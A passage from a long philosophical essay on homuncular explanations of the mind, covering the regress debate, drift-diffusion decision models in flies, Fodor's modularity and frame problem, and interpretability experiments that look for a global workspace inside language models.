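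The comparison with the nail is unfair to analyses like the one Cummins gave of the afterimage. The laws of mechanics directly explain the nail's motion, and the nail can't misjudge how far to go, whereas people do misjudge the size of afterimages and Cummins's analysis explains why. Even a physiologist who had traced every cell involved couldn't explain why the afterimage seems to shrink without knowing that the cells combined distance with retinal size. This explanation depends on how the process is organised, which is as real as the organisation of a carburettor, and it doesn't mention zeros and ones. Searle allows that carburettors can be brass or steel because we define them by their effects. If we define computing by causal organisation, computers can also be made of different materials.

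### Did Attneave and Dennett assume the problem away?

Nizami argues that Attneave and Dennett avoid the regress only by changing what "homunculus" means. He defines a homunculus as a copy of its host, so each homunculus must be as capable as its host. Attneave says a homunculus needn't do everything. Nizami replies that this ignores the definition, and asks what performs the remaining functions. He says Dennett redefines homunculi by making them stupider, but doesn't remove them.

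Defining a homunculus as a full copy can't settle the dispute. By that definition Attneave and Dennett don't believe in homunculi, but we can call their simpler parts something else and still ask whether those parts could do the interpreting. Other parts can perform the functions a simpler homunculus lacks, as the cells that pick out edges do before Attneave's homunculus receives anything. Nizami himself assumes what he needed to show, because he builds the second premise of the regress argument, that interpreting takes the full ability, into the meaning of "homunculus".

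He also finds it odd that Dennett puts the cleverest homunculi near the retina and the stupidest deep in the brain, when most physiologists would expect the opposite. But Dennett's point was that homunculi further in have an easier job because earlier ones have done some of the work, and many simple cells can share that early work.

Nizami has a better objection to the last step. Dennett's stupidest homunculi still have to remember whether to say yes or no, and Nizami points out that remembering and answering are things whole people do. He quotes a 1980 critique by the philosopher Joseph Margolis, who argued that however simple and numerous we make the parts, we will still have to describe them in intentional terms. This objection would be serious if Dennett's analysis stopped at those homunculi, but the comparing circuit goes one step further, to coils and springs that neither remember nor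 answer. Margolis reached his conclusion by "admitting the irreducibility of the intentional", which Dennett denies.

Nizami proposes instead that comparing, deciding and the rest *emerge* from the activity of the brain's enormous number of neurons. He reviews a classification of emergence whose weakest kind includes a clock measuring time through the movement of its gears. Dennett and Cummins could agree that comparing emerges in that sense. In the strongest kind, nobody could explain the new property in terms of the parts, even in principle. Nizami would need comparing or deciding to emerge in this strongest sense to rule out their method, but he gives no independent argument that either does.

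### Which premise each side gives up

Bennett and Hacker, Searle and Nizami all avoid the regress by rejecting its first premise, that a person has an ability because some part interprets something inside. Dennett keeps a weaker version of that premise and rejects the second, that the interpreting requires the ability we want to explain. If he can't say what words like "interpret" mean in this weaker sense, he has to give up the first premise too, and describe the parts without calling them interpreters. He also has to give it up if Searle is right that every zero and one needs a reader, because reading symbols would then require the understanding that Dennett wanted to explain, and the second premise would be true of understanding.

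Bennett and Hacker claim that psychological words, even in a diluted sense, apply only to things that can behave like animals. They must give up that claim if a checkable list is enough to give "sort of believes" a meaning. Searle's argument starts by defining computing as the manipulation of symbols, and he must give up that definition if causal organisation is enough for computing.

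## Must the parts be simpler than the whole?

Hacker and Searle argue that a theorist can't get rid of the interpreter by making the mind's parts simpler. Other critics object to the demand that the parts be simpler. They think a part could be as clever as the whole person and still help explain what the person does.

Richard Rorty noticed in 1979 that other sciences allow explanations in which a part does the same thing as the whole. *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?* (Sober 1982) repeats two of his examples. An animal can digest its food because a parasite inside it digests the food, and the planets may revolve as they do because the parts of their atoms move in the same pattern. Sober jokes that "stupidity is the mark of the mental" if such explanations fail only in psychology.

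The example of the planets is poor physics, since a planet's orbit depends on gravity and the planet's speed, not on what happens inside its atoms. The example of digestion is better. Termites rely on microbes in their guts to digest wood. The microbes do it with enzymes, not with smaller microbes, so there is no regress. In the same way, a clever homunculus leads to a regress only if he needs another clever homunculus inside him.

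### Explaining one act of seeing

Sober argues that the theory of a clever homunculus is informative but wildly false. Some explanations are empty because they couldn't be true. If a biologist defines an animal's fitness as the number of offspring it actually has, she can't use its fitness to explain that number, since nothing explains itself. Other explanations, like the dormitive virtue, are true but tell us almost nothing. The clever homunculus has neither fault. If surgeons opened someone's head and found a team of intelligent little men working between the eyes and the muscles, they would learn a lot about why that person doesn't walk into walls.

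Sober answers by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. We can explain a *token*, a particular event such as someone's seeing this page now, or a *type*, such as seeing in general. A little man who looks at retinal images could explain the token but not the type, because he sees too, and we would still want to know what he and the person have in common.

Dennett (2013), in *If brains are computers, what kind of computers are they?*, recalls an early system for understanding speech that had a real person as one of its parts. The system turned sound into a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies, and then had to identify the speech sounds in it. The engineers didn't know how to program that step, so they hired a phonologist to look at the spectrograms and guess. His guesses explained why the system got a particular sentence right, but not how anything could recognise speech sounds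 from a spectrogram. The engineers had to solve that problem before they could replace him with a program.

Sober concludes that homunculi have to be stupid because psychologists want to know what seeing is, as well as why it happens on a given occasion. But his own examples suggest another way to find out what seeing is. He says that to understand digestion, we want to know the laws that govern how organisms get energy from their surroundings, and how those laws apply to both host and parasite. A biologist might find such laws without showing that the parasite is simpler than its host.

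Joseph Margolis argued in 1980 that we can't know in advance that the parts must be stupider than the whole. As Figdor reports his argument, Freud explained people's behaviour by a complex unconscious, and many psychologists rejected the theory, but not because the unconscious was too clever. This shows that psychologists have been willing to consider such explanations, but it doesn't show that any of them succeeds.

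### When wholes and parts do the same thing

Figdor goes further than Sober and argues that scientists routinely credit a whole and its parts with the same capacity. A machine lifts boxes partly because a camshaft in its engine lifts valve covers. A piano string vibrates, and so do its molecules. A monkey grabs and releases vines as it learns to swing through the trees, while neurons in its brain release glutamate, a chemical that carries signals between cells. Nobody objects that these explanations are circular.

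The monkey is a weak example, because letting go of a vine and letting out a chemical share little except the word "release". Figdor has better examples from psychology. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published a model of learning from rewards, in which a learner comes to anticipate what will happen next. They meant it to apply to groups of neurons as well as to people and dogs. Twenty years later, Roland Suri and Wolfram Schultz used it to simulate real patterns of neural activity.

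A homuncular functionalist could reply that groups of neurons only "sort of" anticipate things. Figdor thinks this reply makes the theory impossible to refute, because whenever scientists find a part that remembers or predicts, the theory's defenders can say that the part isn't *really* remembering or predicting. She also rejects the charge of a mereological fallacy, because she thinks scientists have to find out which things can remember and that the meaning of "remember" doesn't settle it.

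Figdor admits that if a part has the same capacity as the whole, we may still not understand the capacity, but she thinks the remedy is to understand it better wherever it occurs. Rotation is a good model for this. We know roughly what rotation is from spinning tops and drills, which meets what she calls the *familiarity* condition. Equations of angular momentum also help us check whether a planet, a ballerina or an atomic nucleus is rotating, which meets her *objective constraints* condition.

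We know deciding and remembering from doing them ourselves. Figdor argues that mathematical models of behaviour now provide objective constraints as well. Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978.

### Deciding by adding up evidence

The drift-diffusion model describes quick choices between two options. For example, a student looks at a blurry picture and presses one key if it shows a house and another if it shows a face. According to the model,

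1. the student's eyes and brain register the picture;
2. a running total of evidence starts between two boundaries, one for "house" and one for "face";
3. evidence moves the total towards the correct boundary on average, but noise also pushes it back and forth;
4. the student decides as soon as the total reaches either boundary; and
5. the student presses the key.

*A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* explains that the reaction time is the sum of the times for registering the picture, reaching a boundary and making the response. During a short time Δt, the total changes by vΔt plus a random amount whose typical size is σ√Δt. The *drift rate*, v, is higher for clearer pictures, and σ measures the noise.

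Suppose, to simplify, that the student sees a picture of a house in separate glimpses. Each glimpse has a 60% chance of suggesting a house, and the student answers when one option is three glimpses ahead. If the glimpses suggest house, face, house, house, house, the lead for "house" goes 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, and the student answers "house" after five glimpses.

If p is the chance that a glimpse is right and N is the lead required, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^N). With p = 0.6 and N = 3, that is 1 / (1 + (2/3)³), or about 77%.

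| Picture | Lead required | Correct answers | Average number of glimpses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry (p = 0.6) | 3 | 77% | 8.1 |
| Blurry (p = 0.6) | 6 | 92% | 25.2 |
| Clear (p = 0.8) | 3 | 98% | 4.8 |
| Clear (p = 0.8) | 6 | Over 99.9% | 10.0 |

A blurrier picture makes the student slower and less accurate. Requiring a smaller lead saves time but causes more mistakes, just as real people make more mistakes when an experimenter tells them to hurry.

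### From people to flies, and from flies to neurons

Ratcliff's model came from data on people, so nobody could assume it would fit an insect. In 2014 Shamik DasGupta, Clara Howcroft Ferreira and Gero Miesenböck found that it fits fruit flies. Figdor stresses that this was a discovery, since the researchers couldn't choose where the model would fit.

In *Dendritic Integration of Sensory Evidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, Groschner, Chan Wah Hak and colleagues (2018) used electric shocks to train flies to avoid an odour at a particular concentration. Each fly then walked along a narrow chamber where a stream of air with that concentration met a stream with a weaker one, and the researchers timed how long it spent where the streams met. Flies chose quickly and accurately when the weaker stream had a tenth of the trained concentration, but were slow and made many mistakes when it had nine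 tenths. The model fits these results if about 1.3 seconds of each reaction time was spent on things other than deciding, mostly walking.

This doesn't yet help Figdor against homuncular functionalism, because it shows only that one model fits two kinds of whole animal, and a fly isn't part of a person. The fly's neurons are a better example for her. Groschner and colleagues studied about 160 of the roughly 100,000 cells in the fly's brain, a group that affects how long the choice takes. Each input from other neurons raises a cell's voltage slightly, and in their tests a cell needed between 4 and 30 inputs to reach its firing threshold. When the two concentrations were similar, the voltage climbed slowly and unsteadily. The average time before a cell first fired matched the time flies took to decide.

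Wong, Talbot and Miesenböck (2023), in *Transient photocurrents in a subthreshold evidence accumulator accelerate perceptual decisions*, tested whether the cells only echoed a decision made elsewhere in the fly's brain. They engineered flies so that red light would raise the voltage of these cells, then switched the light on for a fortieth of a second as a fly reached the point where the streams met. This had the effect of at most three ordinary inputs, far too few to make a resting cell fire. The flies chose sooner, especially when the choice was hard, and were slightly less accurate. The light made no difference when a different group of neurons was sensitive to it. A single pulse also affected choices made some time later, which makes sense if the cells were keeping a running total.

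So these cells and the fly both accumulate evidence up to a threshold. This is a much better example of a shared capacity than the monkey and its neurons.

### Does a shared equation mean a shared capacity?

Figdor concedes that even if one equation fits two things, words like "decide" may not mean the same for both. The best reply to her argument develops this point. The drift-diffusion equation also describes a speck of pollen in a narrow channel of slowly moving water. The current is the drift, and the jostling of the water molecules is the noise. The speck is more likely to reach the downstream end first, and it usually takes longer if the current is weak, but nobody thinks it has decided where to go.

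Rotating is just moving as the equations describe, but deciding seems to involve more than a total that drifts until it reaches a boundary. Figdor could answer that the pollen has no evidence to add up, and she does require researchers to identify the stimuli and responses that a model is about. But then a good fit to the equation isn't enough, and we have to ask what else a neuron would need in order to decide.

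To make decisions, a cell might need to be able to get things wrong. A fly makes a mistake when it walks towards the odour that came with shocks. Groschner and colleagues also classified the cells' responses as correct or incorrect, by whether a cell fired after the odour changed in the cell's preferred direction. But firing at the wrong moment is a mistake only because of the cell's job in the fly. Groschner and colleagues also describe the adding up of inputs as a "generic process". If adding up inputs were enough to make a decision, neurons all over the brain would be making decisions constantly.

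The fly experiments also look like a success for the method Figdor rejects. To choose which way to walk, the fly uses its sense of smell, its legs and what it learned from the shocks, whereas each cell only has to add up its inputs. The researchers explained part of how the cell does this. A protein called Shal, which doesn't itself accumulate evidence, lets electric charge out of the cell, which weakens the effect of each input. Flies with too much Shal in these cells take longer over hard choices.

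Figdor is right that the parts needn't be simpler at *every* step. Even if a cell has the same capacity as the fly, we learn something by finding the cell. But she also wants scientists to explain how the things at each level have the capacity. Since a brain is finite, there must be some smallest thing that has it, and we can explain how that thing has it only by citing parts that don't. So although Figdor calls the requirement to discharge homunculi idle, the series must end on her account as well as on Dennett's.

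### Neurons that look for work

Dennett changed his mind about neurons for a different reason. In his 2008 essay, he regrets having described the parts of the mind as a "committee" and the simplest ones as replaceable by a "machine". These words suggest an orderly office. That picture suits a computer, where every circuit gets the power it needs and a scheduler shares out processing time. But he came to think that neurons must compete for energy and raw materials, and that the winners are those that make useful connections and gain influence. In his Oxford talk, he compares the brain to unregulated capitalism, where cooperation is "an intermittent achievement, not a precondition".

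His evidence includes the brain's ability to reorganise itself. When the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich sewed two of a monkey's fingers together, the brain area that represented them shrank, freeing the rest for other uses. When the stitches came out, the area soon grew back. In *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, a 2013 Edge interview, Dennett asks why the spare neurons should be so eager to take on new work. He answers, in a passage reproduced in the forum post *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc*, that they are "unemployed". A neuron without work stops receiving certain chemicals from other cells and eventually dies.

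Dennett doesn't think neurons are conscious. "If individual neurons are conscious then so is athlete's foot," he writes. In Big Think's *When Daniel Dennett Changes His Mind*, he says a neuron is ultimately a machine but also an agent. He therefore thinks he stopped dividing the mind "at least one step too early". In the Oxford talk, he places the real robots "down among the motor proteins", the molecules that move things inside a cell.

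But neurons might take on new work without wanting anything. A reader commenting on the interview suggested that the brain is balancing its load, as some computer programs do by following simple local rules. Conscious Entities, a blog about the mind, objects that Dennett confuses what neurons do as cells, such as feeding and growing, with what they do as neurons, such as firing. Dennett's description would be more useful if it predicted something these alternatives don't, such as that neurons will keep connections that help them survive but make the brain work worse.

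### Working down from the mind and up from the neuron

If neurons are agents, intentional descriptions still apply at the level where Dennett originally expected them to stop. Gessell and De Brigard think this threatens his method. They agree that neurons are much more than switches. Neurons can pass signals through direct links between cells, release chemicals that affect whole circuits, and apparently carry signals about more than one stimulus at a time.

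Dennett can answer that the unintelligent level is lower than he thought. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he calls the simplest moving parts inside neurons "motiveless automata". Gessell and De Brigard consider this answer but see a further problem. A psychologist who works down from memory expects to find parts that store information and parts that retrieve it. A neuroscientist who works up from neurons may group them by what matters to the neurons. Suppose she finds a network that predicts whether some property P is present, but P appears nowhere in the psychologist's analysis of memory. The psychologist's hierarchy and the neuroscientist's don't match, and researchers who see the network become active won't know which one to use to interpret the activity.

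This could happen, but Gessell and De Brigard's example is hypothetical, and a complicated part can still have a simple job. Someone who sorts letters has opinions and plans, but they matter to an explanation of how letters reach the right town only if they affect the sorting, as they would if she went on strike. Similarly, a neuron's needs matter to an explanation of memory only if they affect how it handles signals.

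The fly experiments show that the two hierarchies can match. Researchers who worked down from the fly's choices and up from its cells' voltages arrived at the same running total. But the fly was making a simple choice, and human memory may be much harder to divide up.

### Can something care if its parts don't?

Dennett also used his new view to explain why many people think a computer could never care about anything. The reason he suggests is that nothing inside a computer faces risks or opportunities, "so it doesn't have to care", not that computers are made of silicon.

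*Desire homuncularism*, an abstract that builds on Dennett's suggestion and on work by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, goes further and claims that real caring requires parts that care. It compares a corporation with a volunteer club. A corporation still aims to make a profit after it replaces an employee, but a club's goals shift when members come and go, because those goals depend on what the members want. The club is also harder to fool, because someone would have to deceive each member separately, whereas changing the numbers in a spreadsheet could satisfy the corporation's goal. On this view, a mind that really cares is like the club, while AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, doesn't care about winning. Today's language models may not care about anything either.

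Neither comparison shows that caring requires caring parts. A burglar alarm with twenty different sensors is harder to fool than an alarm with one, but none of the sensors cares about burglars. If the corporation doesn't really care about profit, then caring parts aren't enough either, since its employees care about many things.

If everything that cares needed parts that care, those parts would need caring parts of their own, and the regress would start again. The abstract avoids this with Deacon's account of how the simplest purposes arise. Two physical processes that would each soon run down can keep each other going by slowing each other down, although neither cares about anything. But if purposes can arise from parts that don't care, a defender of the view has to explain why complex desires can't.

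## Fodor: why general reasoning may resist decomposition

Fifteen years after he told the story of the little man with a library, Jerry Fodor argued that psychologists may never manage to divide general reasoning among simpler parts. A part with a small job, such as finding the edges in an image, needs very little information. But a person deciding what to believe may need anything they know, and Fodor couldn't see how parts that each have only a little information could make that decision.

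### What makes a part a module

Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, revived faculty psychology, an old approach that explains the mind by several different mechanisms and studies each one before asking how they interact. Faculty psychologists had divided the mind in two ways. A *horizontal* faculty, such as memory, serves every subject, so you use the same memory for faces and phone numbers. A *vertical* faculty handles one subject, such as language, largely with its own resources. Fodor's modules are vertical faculties. He gave nine marks of a module, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists in his order. In plain words:

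1. It deals with one kind of subject matter.
2. It works whether we want it to or not. You can't choose to hear your own language as mere noise.
3. The rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps.
4. It is fast.
5. It can't use most of what the person knows.
6. Its output is simple. Vision might deliver "dog", but not "the dog that bit my uncle".
7. It has a fixed place in the brain.
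8. It breaks down in characteristic ways.
9. It develops in children at a characteristic pace and in a characteristic order.

Fodor didn't offer these as a definition, and he thought a system could be more or less modular. But he called the fifth mark, *informational encapsulation*, perhaps the most important. His best-known example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines have equal length, but one has ordinary arrowheads on its ends and the other has arrowheads that point inwards. The second line looks longer, even after you measure both and know that they are equal. Whatever determines how long the lines look doesn't use this knowledge.

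Another of Fodor's examples helps answer the objection that the visual system consults this knowledge but gives it too little weight. It shows that some information reaches the visual system and some doesn't. When you move your eyes, the room seems to stay still because the visual system takes account of the commands sent to the eye muscles. But if you gently push the side of your eye with a finger, the room seems to jump, even though you know exactly what your finger is doing.

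Encapsulation makes a part easy to study. If the part that estimates length uses only the image and a few assumptions about the world, a psychologist can work out what it does without knowing everything else the person believes.

### Anything might matter, and so might everything together

Fodor thought that central cognition, his name for general reasoning and belief formation, works the opposite way. Since we can't observe it directly, he modeled it on scientific confirmation, which he said has two features.

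The first is that confirmation is *isotropic*, meaning that anything we know may turn out to be relevant to any question. In the late 1970s, the geologist Walter Alvarez and his father Luis, a physicist, wanted to know how long a thin layer of clay in Italy had taken to form. The clay dated from when the dinosaurs died out. Dust from meteorites contains the metal iridium and settles on the Earth at a fairly steady rate, so they expected to work out the time from the amount of iridium. They found about thirty times the normal level, far too much for a slow fall of dust. In 1980 they and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had hit the Earth and caused the extinction. The composition of meteorites had turned out to be relevant to the extinction of the dinosaurs, which few people studying fossils ten years earlier would have expected.

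The second feature is that confirmation is *Quinean*, after W. V. Quine, who held that our beliefs face the evidence together. We judge a belief partly by how well it fits with all the others, and by whether it makes the whole system simpler or more plausible. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying slightly from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune almost exactly where he had predicted. Mercury was off course too, by about 43 arcseconds a century, so he proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever confirmed a sighting of it. Astronomers were still reasonable to look for it rather than give up Newton's theory, because that theory explained so much else. Once Einstein's 1915 theory explained the same things and Mercury's orbit as well, it was no longer reasonable to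 believe in Vulcan, even though Mercury's path had not changed.

The two features are easy to confuse. Isotropy concerns which beliefs can count as evidence, and in the dinosaur case one unexpected fact was enough. A Quinean judgement depends on a property of the whole system of beliefs, such as its simplicity, which you can't find by examining any single belief.

### Why sealed-off parts can't share the work

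Fodor's argument against a modular account of central cognition goes roughly like this.

1. A module can consult only its own limited store of information.
2. To settle what to believe, a system must be able to use anything the person knows, and must judge how well a belief fits with the rest.
3. So no module can settle what to believe.
4. A group of modules can't settle it either, unless something else combines their answers, and that part would need the very access that the modules lack.

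Suppose a committee has one expert on fossils, one on clay and one on meteorites, and none of them can read the others' files. The committee's chair then has to notice that a fact about meteorites bears on a question about dinosaurs. This leaves the chair with nearly all the intelligence we wanted to explain, just as the one who chooses had when Valéry divided the inventor in two.

This is a good argument against explaining central cognition by modules, but homuncular functionalism doesn't need modules. It needs only parts that are simpler than the whole, and a simple part can have access to everything. A library assistant who fetches books by shelf number can reach the whole collection without understanding any of the books. Fodor suggested that horizontal faculties might carry out the nonmodular processes. He also credited logicians with showing that a computation of any complexity can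 be built from a small set of basic operations. If general reasoning is a computation, it has simple parts in at least that sense.

In 1983, Fodor's pessimism was mainly about research. He thought that modules might be the only cognitive systems we had any serious hope of understanding, and said that convincing arguments for nonmodularity should be "received with considerable gloom". His half-joking "first law of the nonexistence of cognitive science" was that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. His worst case was reasoning by analogy, which connects subjects that nobody had thought were related. Murphy (2019), in *On Fodor's First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science*, notes that much of the research after Fodor's book focused on the modules. The law would lead us to expect this focus, but the focus may also partly explain why we know so little about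 central cognition.

### The cost of considering everything

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor argued that the problem is deeper, because the idea of the mind as a computer, which he had long defended, probably doesn't cover central cognition. The title answers the psychologist Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works* (1997), which had combined that idea with the idea of many evolved modules.

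In the kind of computation Fodor meant, each step depends only on the form of the symbols it operates on, just as the clerk comparing 110 with 101 only has to look at the marks. But how much a thought matters often depends on what else you think. His example is the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow, which matters if you plan to sail to Chicago but not if you plan to drive. The thought has the same form in both cases, so a process that uses only its form can't determine whether it matters.

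The conclusion doesn't follow from this alone. Each gate in the comparing circuit also responds only to the wires that reach it, yet the output depends on both numbers as wholes. A series of local steps can detect a global property if the steps are connected in the right way. Fodor answered that a process could always take in the whole plan, or the whole set of beliefs, but that this would take far too long. Checking whether 300 independent statements could all be true together by listing every combination of true and false would mean considering 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Researchers in AI had met a version of this as the *frame problem*, the problem of getting a program to ignore the many things that don't matter without first checking each of them.

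Fodor's 2000 argument rests on how much computation exhaustive checking would take. People usually decide what to believe within seconds, so they can't be checking everything. Most of the replies to Fodor are proposals about what people do instead.

### More modules, or better shortcuts

Fodor rejected his followers' conclusion that the mind is entirely modular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers hold this view, even of the systems responsible for thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* says that evolutionary psychologists enthusiastically took up his work on modules and that he "vehemently" resisted how they extended it. On their view, there might be one module for spotting cheats, another for judging what other people want, and so on for each problem our ancestors regularly faced.

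Fodor objected that something has to send each problem to the right module. A module for spotting cheats should start only when people are exchanging favours, but recognising an exchange of favours takes a good deal of understanding. If another module does the recognising, something has to decide what goes to that one, and this regress eventually requires a part that can deal with any subject. The anthropologist Clark Barrett answered the objection in 2005 by comparing modules to enzymes. Each enzyme in a cell meets a mixture of molecules and reacts only with those that fit, so nothing has to sort them first. Modules could work similarly if everything were available to all of them, but that would give up much of what Fodor meant by encapsulation.

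The defenders of many modules were content to give up encapsulation. Pinker said he used "module" to mean a part specialised for a job, like an organ of the body, and not one sealed off from the rest. Carruthers distinguished two senses of encapsulation. A system is encapsulated in Fodor's sense if there is some body of information that it can never use. It is encapsulated in a weaker sense if it can use only a little information on any one occasion, even though no particular item is off limits. The weaker sense is compatible with isotropy, since any fact might be among the few that the system uses.

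Fodor's opponents had often argued that only encapsulated systems could work fast enough. Richard Samuels replied that a system can also save time by taking shortcuts. For example, it could look first at what it used recently or at what worked in similar cases, and stop when it finds something good enough. Fodor had already considered shortcuts in 2000 and asked how we choose between them. The best shortcut depends on the case, and anything we know may be relevant to working out which case we are in.

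That is Ryle's regress about choosing a maxim, and it stops in the same way if habit or training triggers the shortcut. But then habit or training will sometimes trigger the wrong one, and the relevant fact will sometimes go unnoticed.

People do miss relevant facts in this way. In experiments in the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in front of it. Minutes earlier, the students had read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army among several roads. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different sides. Only about 30% thought of it unprompted, and about 75% did after a hint that the story might help. Without the hint, most students failed at reasoning by analogy, which was Fodor's favourite example. Pinker complained that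 Fodor judged ordinary thinking by the achievements of science, which took many people a very long time. The experiment supports Pinker, although nobody has explained how the 30% found the answer.

### A shared workspace

Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed a different way to save time in a 2005 paper, "Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem". Baars had devised the theory in the 1980s as an account of consciousness. It describes the brain as many specialists working at once, together with a workspace that holds very little. Whatever enters the workspace goes out to all of the specialists. The process then repeats:

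1. The workspace broadcasts its present contents, such as a question.
2. Every specialist checks, at the same time as the others, whether it has anything to contribute.
3. Those that do compete for the workspace.
4. The winner's contribution becomes the next broadcast.

Shanahan and Baars thought Fodor's problem looked hopeless because he pictured one central process going through everything the person knows. If a thousand specialists each need a hundredth of a second to check a message, they take ten seconds one after another but only a hundredth of a second all at once. Nobody has to know in advance which specialist will be useful. In the committee from earlier, the chair could read the question aloud and wait for the meteorite expert to speak up.

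This answer handles isotropy well, replacing a clever chair with a very simple one, but it is less convincing about Quinean judgements. No specialist has information about how well physics as a whole fits together with or without Vulcan, so none can supply the answer. The competition also picks the strongest contribution, which helps only if the strongest is usually the most relevant. Learning might make this true, but we would still need to explain what the specialists learned.

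### Building a general reasoner is not explaining one

Engineers have since built systems that deal with almost any subject. A language model learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. It isn't encapsulated with respect to what it is reading, because each token can affect how the model processes every later one. In recent examples from one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, activity inside the network reflected a bug in some code, the function of a protein given as a sequence, and the fact that some search results were a trick.

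Some philosophers think the success of such networks counts against Fodor. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), Cameron Buckner argues that networks that learn from experience can supply general-purpose faculties, such as memory, imagination and attention, which Fodor thought philosophers like Hume had relied on without explaining. Fodor had already argued in 2000 that networks wouldn't help, because what a unit in a network represents depends on its connections. In a network, the same belief therefore couldn't be central to one theory and marginal to another, the way the thought about the wind is central to one plan and irrelevant to another.

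If language models do reason generally, they are a counterexample to the strongest version of the argument that general reasoning takes too much computation. They run on ordinary digital computers, so every step is a small, local piece of arithmetic, and they answer within seconds or minutes. A defender of Fodor could still say that the models approximate good judgement without being sensitive to their beliefs as a whole, although people may only approximate good judgement too.

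Even if a language model fully succeeded at general reasoning, that wouldn't show how to explain such reasoning by decomposition. Fodor pointed out in 1983 that one machine might add two numbers in a single basic operation, by measuring voltages, while another gets the same result through a series of smaller computations. You can't tell which is which from their answers alone. Dennett's programmer knew her program's parts because she had drawn the flow charts. The engineers who train a language model don't write a part for each subcapacity, so they have to look inside afterwards to find out how it works. Fodor's first law (the more global a cognitive process is, the less anybody understands it) could turn out to be as true of the model as of us.

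### Looking for a workspace in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked inside the company's own models and, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported something like the arrangement Baars described. They started from what a model is in a position to say. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of workspace theory that inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention that the Anthropic report was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with one of the team.

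For each token it reads, a model keeps a long list of numbers that its layers revise in turn. The last layer's list gives a score to every possible next token. To interpret a list from a middle layer, Gurnee and colleagues

1. calculated how a slight change to the list would alter the final layer's lists, for that token and all later ones;
2. averaged the result over many positions in a thousand texts, which leaves the general effect of the change and removes what is peculiar to one context; and
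3. used the model's own last step to turn that effect into a score for each token.

The method computes softmax(W · norm(J h)), where h is the list at a middle layer, J is the average of ∂h_final/∂h, and W is the model's table for turning final lists into scores. The "norm" function rescales the list, and "softmax" turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. A table of sensitivities like J is called a Jacobian, which is why the method is named the *Jacobian lens*. It yields a direction in the model's activity for each token in the model's vocabulary, such as a "spider" direction that makes the model more likely to output "spider" now or later. Typically about 25 of these directions are active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

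The most informative experiments swap two directions. If a list contained five units of "spider" and one of "ant", the swap would leave one of "spider" and five of "ant" and change nothing else. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens finds it in the middle layers, and after the swap the model answers 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues also checked that the "spider" direction wasn't just encoding the answer 8. Swapping the intermediate concept worked only in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had the answer.

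Another experiment exchanged "Spanish" for "French" while the model answered questions about a Spanish passage.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

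So the model can use the fact that a passage is in Spanish in more than one way, and only some of these ways depend on these directions. Removing the ten most active directions at each position also impaired some abilities more than others. The model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but with the heaviest removal its accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero. Its performance on arithmetic problems fell much less if it could write out its working.

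### Does this bear on Fodor's argument?

It bears most directly on his complaint about networks. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, replacing "France" with "China", in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to suit China. A network can therefore carry one concept into different contexts and use it differently in each. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

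The experiments also show that some of a model's reasoning divides into steps. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answers 49, and the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 coming to the top in successively later layers. This is the kind of analysis Cummins gave of multiplying in his head, except that here the steps were observed inside the system. The result counts against a strict reading of the first law, under which nobody could learn anything about how a nonmodular system reasons.

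But Gurnee and colleagues found only half of what Shanahan and Baars described. They found a format that many later computations can read, but did not find a set of specialists that take turns writing in it. They say they have no evidence of encapsulated modules outside the workspace, and that a language model has no obviously separate input processors.

The questions were also much easier than Fodor's. "The animal that spins webs" identifies the fact the model needs to look up, but a question about dinosaurs doesn't mention iridium. None of the experiments tested whether a model judges a belief by how well it fits with everything else it has learned, as the astronomers did with Vulcan.

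The small size of the workspace makes the problem of relevance harder to avoid. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens picked up only about six of those it had read so far. Something must determine which few concepts become active out of all those the model could use. In the question about webs, the swap replaced "spider" only after earlier processing had produced it. Fodor thought nobody would understand how that processing finds the right concept. To test his claim, researchers could ask a model a question like the Alvarezes', in which the useful fact comes from a subject the question never mentions, and trace what made that fact active.

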